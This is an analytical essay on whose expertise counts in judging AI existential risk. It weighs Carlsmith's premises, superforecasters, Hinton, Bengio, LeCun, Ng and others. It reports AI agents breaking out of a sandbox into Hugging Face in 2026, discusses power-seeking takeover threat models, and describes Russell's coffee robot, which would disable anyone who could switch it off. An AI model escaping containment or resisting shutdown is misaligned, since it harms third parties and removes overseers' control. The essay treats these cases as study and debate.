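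The choice of experts can also distort the question. Fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated sheep farms in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Collins and colleagues describe how government scientists saw a problem of radioactive decay, soil and vegetation. The farmers' extensive knowledge of how sheep lived on those hills also mattered, but the scientists did not think it relevant. Something similar could happen with AI. If machine learning scientists define the problem, they will naturally ask how intelligent the systems will become and whether training can fix their goals. They may not think to consult people who know how regulators, armies and markets behave.

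Collins and colleagues would let a mixed group of technical experts and social scientists decide which fields are relevant. They also separate technical questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is, from political ones, such as how much risk a society should accept. A Turing laureate has no more say than any other citizen on the political questions.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a rough idea of how much of the AI risk claim lies outside machine learning. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could do with more power. He divides the argument that such systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises,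 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far | Knowledge it mainly calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | Machine learning, some economics |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Economics, some machine learning |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Machine learning, some economics |
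| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Politics, economics, security |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Security, politics, forecasting |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Ethics |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.051, or about 5 percent, which is Carlsmith's result. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He did not sort the premises by field, and someone else might fill in the last column differently, because most premises involve more than one field.

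The third premise is closest to Hinton's and Bengio's work. Carlsmith thinks current methods make it hard to control a system's goals, because developers select systems that perform well on some measure without directly choosing or understanding what those systems aim at. But the premise also depends on whether managers would want to use a system that might be unsafe, and the threat of lawsuits and regulation could deter them.

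The fourth premise requires damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, so much depends on how people respond to them. He notes that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that scientists have refrained from cloning people, but the world's record on climate change makes him pessimistic about international cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was arguably an accident of the kind he had in mind. A political scientist may well be better able than a computer scientist to judge how governments will respond to it.

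Knowing how backpropagation works is little help in judging the fifth premise, which depends on whether AI systems could hack computers, raise money, recruit people and stay hidden despite the defences of the time. Carlsmith considers success far from certain. Systems that wanted more computing power might need chip factories, which cost billions of dollars, and developing new weapons could take laboratories that people would notice.

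In May 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, reviewed Carlsmith's argument and gave its fifth premise a probability of 5 percent. If all the other figures stay the same, the total falls from 5.1 to 0.6 percent. If the fifth premise is put at 80 percent instead, the total rises to 10.3 percent. The higher total is sixteen times the lower one, even with no change in anyone's views about neural networks.

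The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. They gave 80, 90 and 58 percent, which multiply to about 42 percent, compared with his 21. But they gave only 25, 5 and 40 percent for the last three, and put the overall risk at about 1 percent. (A group's combined figures for the premises need not multiply to its combined total.) Their overall estimate was lower than Carlsmith's entirely because of the last three premises, on which expertise in machine learning helps least. Two parties can therefore broadly agree about the technology and still disagree by a factor of five about the danger, though this doesn't show that the superforecasters were right.

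Views about machine learning can change the total just as much, however. Someone who believes that training can easily prevent power-seeking might put the third premise at 5 percent, and the total would again fall to 0.6 percent. A listener who defers completely to an alarmed machine learning scientist, and treats the first and third premises as certain, would get a total of about 20 percent. That total would fall to 2.5 percent if he agreed with the superforecasters about the fifth premise, and rise to more than 60 percent if he instead put the fourth and fifth premises at 90 percent each. Even if he trusted Hinton's knowledge of neural networks completely, he would still have to judge the other premises.

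The number of non-technical premises proves little, since one could split the third premise into several technical steps. Carlsmith acknowledges that long chains of premises can lower the total probability, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises is false. With low and high values for the premises, his total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His 2021 estimate of 65 percent for the first premise now looks low. Raising it to 100 percent would bring the total to about 8 percent.

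### The wrong experts

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who takes AI risk very seriously, makes a similar argument. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he classifies the people who dismiss the risk and calls one group the "wrong experts". He argues that most AI researchers are experts in a single branch, such as computer vision or neural networks, and that their skill in building AI does not make them experts in keeping it safe, just as not every software developer is an expert in security. He compares them to someone who knows everything about cement but not where a building's emergency exits should go.

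Yampolskiy aimed this argument at sceptics, but it also applies to the researchers who issue warnings. In the spring of 2023, Hinton and Bengio knew a great deal about building AI but had only recently begun to think hard about its dangers. Anyone who dismisses their warnings for this reason cannot consistently cite LeCun's Turing Award to reassure people.

If most AI researchers are the wrong experts, the right ones are presumably AI safety researchers like Yampolskiy, who writes that they broadly agree the risk deserves attention. But many people enter the field because they are already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fire engineers, who can inspect buildings that have burned. Carlsmith admits that he and the people he discusses AI risk with are "heavily selected" for concern about it.

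Smith calls the danger here "epistemic squatting." In his view, experts are in practice the people whom other members of their community accept as experts, and such a community can claim a question as its own for years without being able to answer it. His examples are string theory and one school of macroeconomics. He does not mention AI safety, which at least has experiments on existing systems to learn from. Surveys can measure how much machine learning researchers know about that work, but not whether safety researchers are right about systems that don't exist yet.

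### A question that no field owns

Pauling trespassed on medicine, and Seitz on climate science and the study of smoking. It is much harder to say whose field Hinton entered, because no established discipline trains people to judge whether machines will take control from humans. An economist or a general who answers that question trespasses on machine learning as much as Hinton trespasses on economics or defence. A reviewer in American Scientist raised a related objection to Collins and Evans, writing that their account of expertise makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant but works less well when many are in contention.

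*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives an example of the same difficulty from the Covid-19 pandemic: an expert on the evolution of viruses will typically be unable to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. It also argues that outsiders who try to work out which of two experts to trust come close to trespassing themselves. If so, a layperson who decides between Hinton and his critics by comparing their motives has no better basis for judgment than they do.

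One response would be to keep quiet, but that would leave the decisions to people who are willing to speak anyway. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts from other fields had different duties towards the coronavirus than towards most scientific questions. They should defer to specialists on vaccination, but they might have a duty not to defer on a problem as new and urgent as the coronavirus. AI risk is newer still, and there are fewer specialists to defer to.

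If everyone who answers the question is trespassing outside their expertise, machine learning scientists have a good claim to be the best placed to start, because the other experts depend on them. A military analyst cannot say whether an army could stop a rogue AI system without some idea of what the system could do, and Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises arise only if such systems would seek power. Knowledge of the systems is therefore necessary for a reliable answer, though not sufficient, and fewer people have it than have opinions about politics.

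Ballantyne himself suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions. He suggests that they work with colleagues from the other fields who can test their answers, and never trespass alone. Bengio's international report, which drew on many other experts, is a reasonable attempt at this. Hinton is much closer to trespassing alone when he gives an interviewer a percentage.

Hinton could also avoid trespassing by speaking conditionally, which Ballantyne allows. He could say that if companies build agents more capable than people, nobody yet knows how to control them. That claim is mostly about machine learning, and he would leave it to others to judge whether companies will build and release such agents.

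Greater modesty would not necessarily lower Hinton's estimate. A more modest Pauling would have doubted that vitamin C cured colds, but Hinton already expresses doubt by giving a figure of 20 percent. If he were more modest, he might say that he can't tell whether the figure is 2 or 60. Someone who is sure that AI will not cause human extinction must also be confident about companies, governments and wars, as well as about neural networks. The charge of trespassing is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone's exact probabilities and dates. It is a weaker objection to the 2023 statement, which gave neither.

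## The rival appeal to Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng

A layperson who wants to trust a famous machine learning scientist about AI risk could choose LeCun or Ng instead of Hinton or Bengio. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Ng taught machine learning to a large part of the industry. Both think human extinction from AI is too far-fetched to guide policy. Their prestige presumably counts against the warning if prestige is evidence at all, but how far to trust them depends partly on their reasons.

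### LeCun's reasons

LeCun has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people connect the two because humans evolved as social animals, among whom dominance helped individuals survive and reproduce. Machines have no such history. Bojić (2025), in *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, compared six long interviews with the three Turing laureates and found LeCun still making this argument in 2024. LeCun expected machines to become smarter than people, but thought domination would require "hard-wired drives", which engineers could leave out.

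Hinton's warning does not depend on such a drive, because he expects agents to seek power as a means to almost any goal. Stuart Russell made the same point to LeCun in a 2019 online exchange. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not give it that goal without safeguards. Both men thought a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether engineers would choose one.

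LeCun has a safer design in mind, which he described in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system would use a model of the world to predict the outcomes of possible actions. It would compute a "cost" for each predicted outcome, partly with a formula that training cannot alter, and carry out the plan with the lowest cost. Engineers could write safety rules into that formula, so that any plan in which a person got hurt would have a high cost. A chatbot has no such component and only learns from examples which answers people want. LeCun's design would make a system's goals easier to find and inspect, but engineers would still have to write a formula without loopholes, and a system that failed to predict an injury would not include it in the cost.

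LeCun also doubts that language models can develop into the kind of intelligence people fear. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, after another. If each word has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and no mistake is later corrected, an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1 percent, an answer of 100 words would have a 37 percent chance of being right. LeCun often used this calculation in talks in 2023, but it assumes that a model never corrects a mistake.

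By October 2026 LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software development, where long chains of correct steps matter a great deal. At an event in Seoul, he said that outside these two subjects today's AI replays knowledge people have already gathered, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. This is a large exception, because an AI system would need to be good at software to break into computers or help design its successor. Otherwise LeCun's view of the danger has hardly changed. In Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI develops gradually in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule. He added that building AI with proper safety standards is safer than building a jet.

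LeCun explained in a 2024 podcast interview why he expects people to keep up. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break interviews from that podcast into their premises. LeCun thinks breakthroughs spread too quickly through the industry for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. He expects that if a hostile AI system tried to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant would block the attempt, as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

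Koçak and colleagues compared this reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who called most AI researchers the wrong experts. Both men considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI will gain abilities and whether people could recover from a failure. The comparison with jets works only if people can recover. Aviation became safe over decades as investigators studied crashes and engineers corrected the faults, which nobody could do after a failure that ended humanity.

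After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test AI systems, and said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right, but his explanation fits poorly with his confidence that engineers will make AI safe as they build it, since a company that cannot contain today's agents gives little reassurance about stronger ones. His explanation also implies that agents do not need a drive to dominate to do harm, because these agents broke into another company while doing what someone asked.

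LeCun also attacks the people who issue warnings. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun called effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many followers in AI safety, "super toxic" and said its followers in AI laboratories suffer from "paranoia". Even if this is true of some of them, it does not answer the reasons Hinton and Bengio give.

### Ng's reasons

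Ng made his case most fully in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* in December 2023. He wrote that he had talked to many of the leading people who worry about extinction and still saw no plausible way for AI to cause it. He thought most of their arguments amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not disprove this, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth will not lead hostile aliens here. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people overestimate the probability of disasters they can easily picture.

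Instead of collecting opinions, Ng wanted to break each scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. He gave an example for the next 100 years:

- A top AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000. Today's systems, he argued, already know that people want them to obey the law.
- Other leading AI systems fail to identify and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
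- It gains the means to kill every human being: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million, or one extinction in about a billion years.

Carlsmith used the same method and got about 5 percent, 500,000 times Ng's figure. The gap is partly because Carlsmith included a permanent loss of human power, while Ng counted only the death of everyone, and only by one route. But Ng's probabilities are also very low, and small changes in judgment can raise the result greatly. The law did not stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and they worked as a swarm, so one AI system will not necessarily raise the alarm about another. A break-in is far less extreme than a plan to kill everyone, but someone who took it seriously might put the chance of a murderous goal at 10 percent and the chance that other systems fail to stop it at 50 percent. Even with Ng's 1 percent for the last step,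 the result would be 1 in 2,000. Ng called his calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, though he did believe that the risk was "vanishingly small".

Ng argued in his Senate statement that governments should regulate applications and not models, a position he later defended against SB 1047. President Biden's executive order had singled out models by the amount of computation used to train them, which Ng compared to regulating electric motors by horsepower. He pointed out that even a small motor can drive the machinery in a bioweapons laboratory. He would look instead at what a product does and how many people it reaches, and demand more openness from a company whose chatbot has 100 million users than from a research project with 100 users.

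A rule that covers only applications works well for a faulty medical device or an unfair loan program, but badly for the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were supposed to be confined to a sandbox. Ng wrote that a system a company is still testing, and that no customer can use yet, is technology and not an application. Such a rule would therefore not have applied to the agents, although ordinary laws against hacking might have. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control together with the more immediate risks that Ng considers important, so legislators do not have to choose between them.

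Ng's position has changed little since 2023. In September 2026 he again accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off a wave of similar posts. Constantin found that people were imitating Coxon and saw no sign of a coordinated campaign. Ng had already discussed such motives in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), published in his newsletter, The Batch. He suggested that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world may impress investors, and that people who have raised an alarm feel obliged to keep raising it. But he admitted that motives are hard to guess and said arguments about substance should matter most. In March 2026 he wrote that he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them.

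### How others use their names

In his Senate statement, Ng rejects "simply appealing to authority" as a way to assess AI risk. Other people have still used his name and LeCun's that way, usually indirectly. A politician or journalist seldom has to claim that LeCun's opinion offsets Hinton's, because an audience that hears both can draw that conclusion itself. The organisers of the Senate forum invited Bengio and Russell, as well as Ng and Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. A senator could have left thinking that experts were evenly split, regardless of what Bengio and Ng had argued.

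Politicians also choose which scientists to listen to. France's government put LeCun on its committee on generative AI in September 2023, less than two months before Britain asked Bengio to chair its international report. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on the dangers of AI for senators of both parties, with Hinton and Max Tegmark among the speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). At an event Sanders held with two Chinese experts, a questioner asked whether Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, were exaggerating the danger, according to a transcript by the newsletter Pekingnology.

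Commentators often cite LeCun as the exception among the "godfathers". Forlini introduced him as the only one of the three who was not deeply concerned, and compared his view of the Hugging Face incident with that of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also thought such incidents were preventable. LeCun has appealed to authority himself. The forum writer jai quotes him as calling it a "simple fact" that people who are terrified of human-level AI rarely build AI models. jai replied that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies were worried, which means that LeCun cannot speak for the whole field.

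### Accepting one laureate and dismissing another

Hinton and LeCun won the Turing Award in the same year for related work, so it is inconsistent to treat Hinton's award as a reason to believe him and ignore LeCun's.

A listener may still have another reason to trust one of them more, such as Bengio's years of work on AI safety or a better argument. LeCun runs an AI company, which might be a reason to discount his word. He was raising $1 billion for it in June, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). But the listener is then relying on that reason rather than the prize, and should apply it to everyone. Someone who discounts LeCun for running an AI company should also discount the AI executives who signed the 2023 statement.

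A listener who considers all four scientists equally good judges can use likelihood ratios to calculate how far their views cancel out. Suppose again that a scientist has a 60 percent chance of becoming convinced of the AI risk claim if it is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. Each warning then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and each scientist who remains unconvinced multiplies them by two thirds. A listener who starts at 10 percent and hears from Hinton, Bengio and LeCun ends at about 14 percent, the same as after a single warning. Hearing from Ng as well returns the listener to 10 percent.

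This assumes that Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng formed their views independently. LeCun worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and later with Bengio at Bell Labs, and scientists with this much shared history may make the same mistakes. Hinton and Bengio's agreement is therefore probably weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

### Goldman's problem of two experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other. She can't settle the question herself because she lacks the knowledge their reasons depend on. Goldman asks whether she can still have good grounds for trusting one of them, and suggests five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

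Goldman thinks that a novice who cannot judge the arguments directly may still notice which expert answers the other's objections. This test is risky because a quick, fluent speaker can seem to have won without having the better case. But novices can judge more of the arguments in this dispute than usual. Anyone can change the numbers in Ng's multiplication and see how the result changes, or ask whether LeCun's point about drives answers Russell's example of the coffee robot. Koçak and colleagues found that the opposing sides in their interviews rarely disputed current facts about AI and differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, so a novice who finds out where the experts disagree still can't look up who is right.

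Careful versions of the sceptics' arguments are also hard to find. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) write that critics have mostly argued in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and that few scholars have developed their case rigorously. They reconstruct three of the arguments, including one that Ng also makes, that talk of extinction distracts politicians from present harms. One premise of their version is that such talk increases hype and investment. They find no evidence for this and think ChatGPT explains the investment more simply. However, Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against AI risk, and a sceptic might have constructed a stronger version of the argument.

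For Goldman, agreement among experts counts only to the extent that they formed their views independently. A thousand followers who repeat whatever their guru tells them add no evidence for the guru's view. Both sides of the AI dispute have eminent supporters. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence a science-fiction term in October 2026 (Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). A month earlier, Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of it very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Citing eminent supporters on each side does not help a novice, who would need to know how opinion is distributed across the field and how many of its members have studied the question.

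Third-party appraisals, such as prizes and university posts, are usually the easiest evidence for a layperson to use, but they are almost useless here because scientists on both sides have won the Turing Award. Hinton's Nobel Prize does not break the tie, because the physics committee was not assessing his judgment of danger.

A layperson can investigate the scientists' interests without any technical knowledge, although a motive shows only why someone might be wrong. Goldman puts the most hope in track records. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng have all made predictions about AI that people can check in this way. But a layperson who relied on these track records would have to assume that a scientist who predicts AI's abilities well also judges its dangers well.

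### What the disagreement implies

Opposing opinions of equal weight leave a listener with their original estimate of the risk, which may be a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Some people instead conclude that the question is even and that they can ignore both sides. Equal weight is also ambiguous when the opinions are numbers. Hinton has put the risk at about 20 percent, and Ng's example gives 1 in 10 million. (The two figures cover different periods, and Ng considered only one scenario.) Their simple average is about 10 percent. Another common method, which also treats the two men equally, is to convert both figures to odds, multiply them and take the square root. The result is about 1 in 6,300. Someone who knows only that the experts disagree cannot tell which of these figures to use.

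*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Hinton's independent assessment that the risk is above 50 percent. Hinton has explained that he gives a lower figure in public to allow for the views of people who are less worried. Averaging that lower figure with Ng's therefore counts the sceptics' opinions twice.

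If Anyone Builds It treats the disagreement as a sign of an immature science. It argues that practically every Manhattan Project scientist would have agreed that thermonuclear war could be a global catastrophe. Immaturity usually makes a field safer, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter could not have built a bomb. But AI companies produce powerful systems by training them, without understanding how they work.

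This is plausible but incomplete. The three laureates agree about how backpropagation works, but they have no accepted theory that predicts what goals a much larger network will pursue. Even with such a theory, they might disagree about extinction, because the AI risk claim also concerns companies, armies and governments. Physicists who agreed about how a bomb worked could disagree about whether an arms race would lead to war. The field's immaturity is also a reason to doubt every confident forecast, including LeCun's "zero concerns" and the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

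The disagreement may instead be a reason for caution, because mistaken reassurance could do far more harm than a mistaken warning. Suppose a law would slow AI down and cause 10 million deaths by delaying new medicines, but would also halve the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the law would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if the risk were above 0.25 percent. Even a listener who gave Hinton's estimate only a 2 percent chance of being right, and Ng's a 98 percent chance, would put the risk at 0.4 percent and should support the law. However, the other way of combining their estimates puts the risk at 1 in 6,300, and the law would then cause more deaths than it prevented.

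Ng argues that too much caution also kills people. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he blames exaggerated fears of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged, for millions of early deaths from air pollution from other energy sources. He also expects AI to speed up the response to pandemics. This is a good reason to count the harms of caution, but the example of the law already includes 10 million deaths, and the law can still be justified despite them.

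The assumption that the law would halve the risk is easier to attack. Ng argues that open-source software is often more secure because more people can find and fix its flaws, and LeCun worries about a few companies controlling the systems people get their information from. If a law restricted open models and left AI in the hands of a few careless companies, it might not reduce the risk and could increase it. The possibility that Hinton is right is a reason to look for effective precautions, but it doesn't show that any particular law would be effective.

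Some precautions cost so little that the decision to take them hardly depends on the exact risk. In 2023 Ng asked Congress to fund government agencies to work out the steps by which AI might cause a catastrophe and estimate the probability of each step. People who trust Hinton could support that proposal as readily as people who trust Ng.

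## The view that authority belongs to evidence and institutions

Some people think governments should give little weight to what Hinton, Bengio, LeCun or Ng believes about extinction. They want governments to rely instead on reasons anyone can examine and on institutions that collect and check the evidence. People can hold this view whatever they think of the danger. Some of its defenders think claims of AI risk are badly exaggerated, while Bengio, who is very worried, leads two such institutions.

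### What a government owes the people it restricts

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an estimate has no authority of its own. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race does not, because anyone can ignore the odds. The government's justification can't rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are thinking of rules against releasing AI models openly, which would heavily burden the people and companies that use such models.

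They consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. Car insurers base their estimates on past accidents among similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes. Neither helps estimate how likely companies are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

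A good theory can make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how their frequency relates to their energy, so they can estimate how often catastrophic ones occur. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the main unknowns are technological progress and politics.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record is not a reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They add that overestimates of rare events barely affect a forecaster's score, although one common scoring rule penalizes underestimates severely. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that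 the better forecaster came out ahead. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but that is still more than a person could make.

That leaves guesses, and those in the forecasting tournament Narayanan and Kapoor cite differ by a factor of at least 100. They also suspect the guesses are too high, partly because people often enter AI research believing it can change the world. They set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

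Their argument counts equally against Hinton's 20 percent and Ng's 1 in 10 million, which Ng got by multiplying three guesses. It does not directly affect the 2023 statement, which contained no number. They call the statement "admirably blunt" for that reason, although they strongly disagree with it. But the statement also gave no reasons, so by their standard a government could not use it to justify a restriction.

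Narayanan and Kapoor are right about precise estimates, but their advice to governments does not clearly follow from that. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development because, they say, restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader objected that people who think nobody can estimate a risk can't be confident about what increases it. The demand for justification also applies to companies. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and those people could reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe.

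### A reply from Metaculus

A product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, argued in a published reply that everyone who makes policy relies on some estimate of the risk, and that using words instead of numbers hides how large that estimate is. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another.

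The reply also argues that giving numerical estimates helps people find out why they disagree. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10 percent. The sceptic thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person already expects such an attack and would barely change their estimate.

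The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance of later estimating the probability at one in a thousand should already estimate it at one in 100,000 or higher, at least ten times the stated figure. A reader can catch this mistake only because the example uses numbers, which supports the reply. But the mistake also shows how easily people produce precise figures without a sound basis, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain.

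The strongest evidence in the reply is Metaculus's record on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Its users put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and raised it to 70 percent by 11 February 2022, when some commentators still predicted that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, states have invaded their neighbours many times, and troops were visibly gathering. The example shows that guesses can be useful in politics, which Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it does not show that they are useful for an event with no precedent.

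### Asking experts what they don't know

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology accepts that probability is poorly suited to the question, but he would ask experts more questions instead of ignoring their answers. He explains the problem with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but doesn't know what is on the other three.

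Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Two sides certainly have none, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. A person asked for the probability might extrapolate from the three visible sides and say 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from ignorance and would disappear if the person saw all six sides.

Lohn proposes that each expert divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is then *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and the probability is *C* / (*C* + *N*). An expert who says "25 percent" might mean *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and *I* = 0, which amounts to claiming to know everything relevant. An expert with hardly any evidence either way could give the same answer and mean *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996.

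The difference between ignorance and certainty of safety matters when a listener combines opinions. Suppose that two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, neither has any evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32 percent. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. One standard rule discards the cases where they contradict each other, which leaves 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4 percent. Hinton calls his 20 percent a gut feeling, so much of it may be ignorance, but we can't tell how much from the number alone.

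Lohn concedes that his method still tries to "quantify the unknowable" and that the rules for combining experts' judgments can give strange results. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that three guesses are no better justified than one. His proposal to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe is more useful, since it invites them to give reasons. Lohn adds that great ignorance makes catastrophe highly plausible and might lead governments to act more aggressively. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody knows the risk could therefore still favour strict precautions.

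### The warnings that came earlier

Another objection to relying on famous scientists is that fame determines which dangers the public hears about. Researchers had warned about AI for years before Hinton left Google, mostly about harm it was already causing. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial analysis software misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 percent of white men. Gebru later co-led Google's Ethical AI group and helped write a paper warning that large language models would absorb and amplify the prejudices in their training text. She lost her job in 2020 after a dispute over the paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

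Meredith Whittaker organised Google employees against a contract to build machine vision for military drones, and left the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, which it denies. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's warnings an "autumn-years redemption tour" by someone who had not supported colleagues when they took risks. She said the people who raised concrete concerns earliest were mostly women, particularly women of colour, and that the public listened only when it heard the news "from the father". Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics work, told Fortune she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he had power at the company.

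Part of the difference in attention must be due to the message, since human extinction gets more news coverage than a biased program. Yudkowsky is a fairer comparison because his warning resembled Hinton's. People laughed at Yudkowsky's warning in the White House briefing room in March 2023, but a similar one signed by Hinton and Bengio met no laughter two months later. This supports Whittaker's point about fame.

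Jacob Coxon's case counts against this view. Coxon was 27 and little known, but his post about leaving Anthropic had more than 70 million views by the next day, according to TPT, a public television station. Being an insider may have helped him, but Gebru was also an insider, and no head of government called a summit after she left Google.

Hinton told Rolling Stone India that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google. He had decided not to comment on her firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. He also stood by a remark on CNN that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. He considers being replaced by a more intelligent machine a more serious threat than discrimination, although he said discrimination was already happening and needed urgent attention.

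Hinton's answer about which danger is worse is reasonable if one accepts his estimate of the risk, but it does not address the complaint about who was heard. He could also have discussed Gebru's paper without taking a side on her departure. But Whittaker's own case against his warning is weaker. She saw no sign that AI models were conscious and said people could unplug the servers. Hinton's argument does not require consciousness, and he expects capable agents to resist being switched off.

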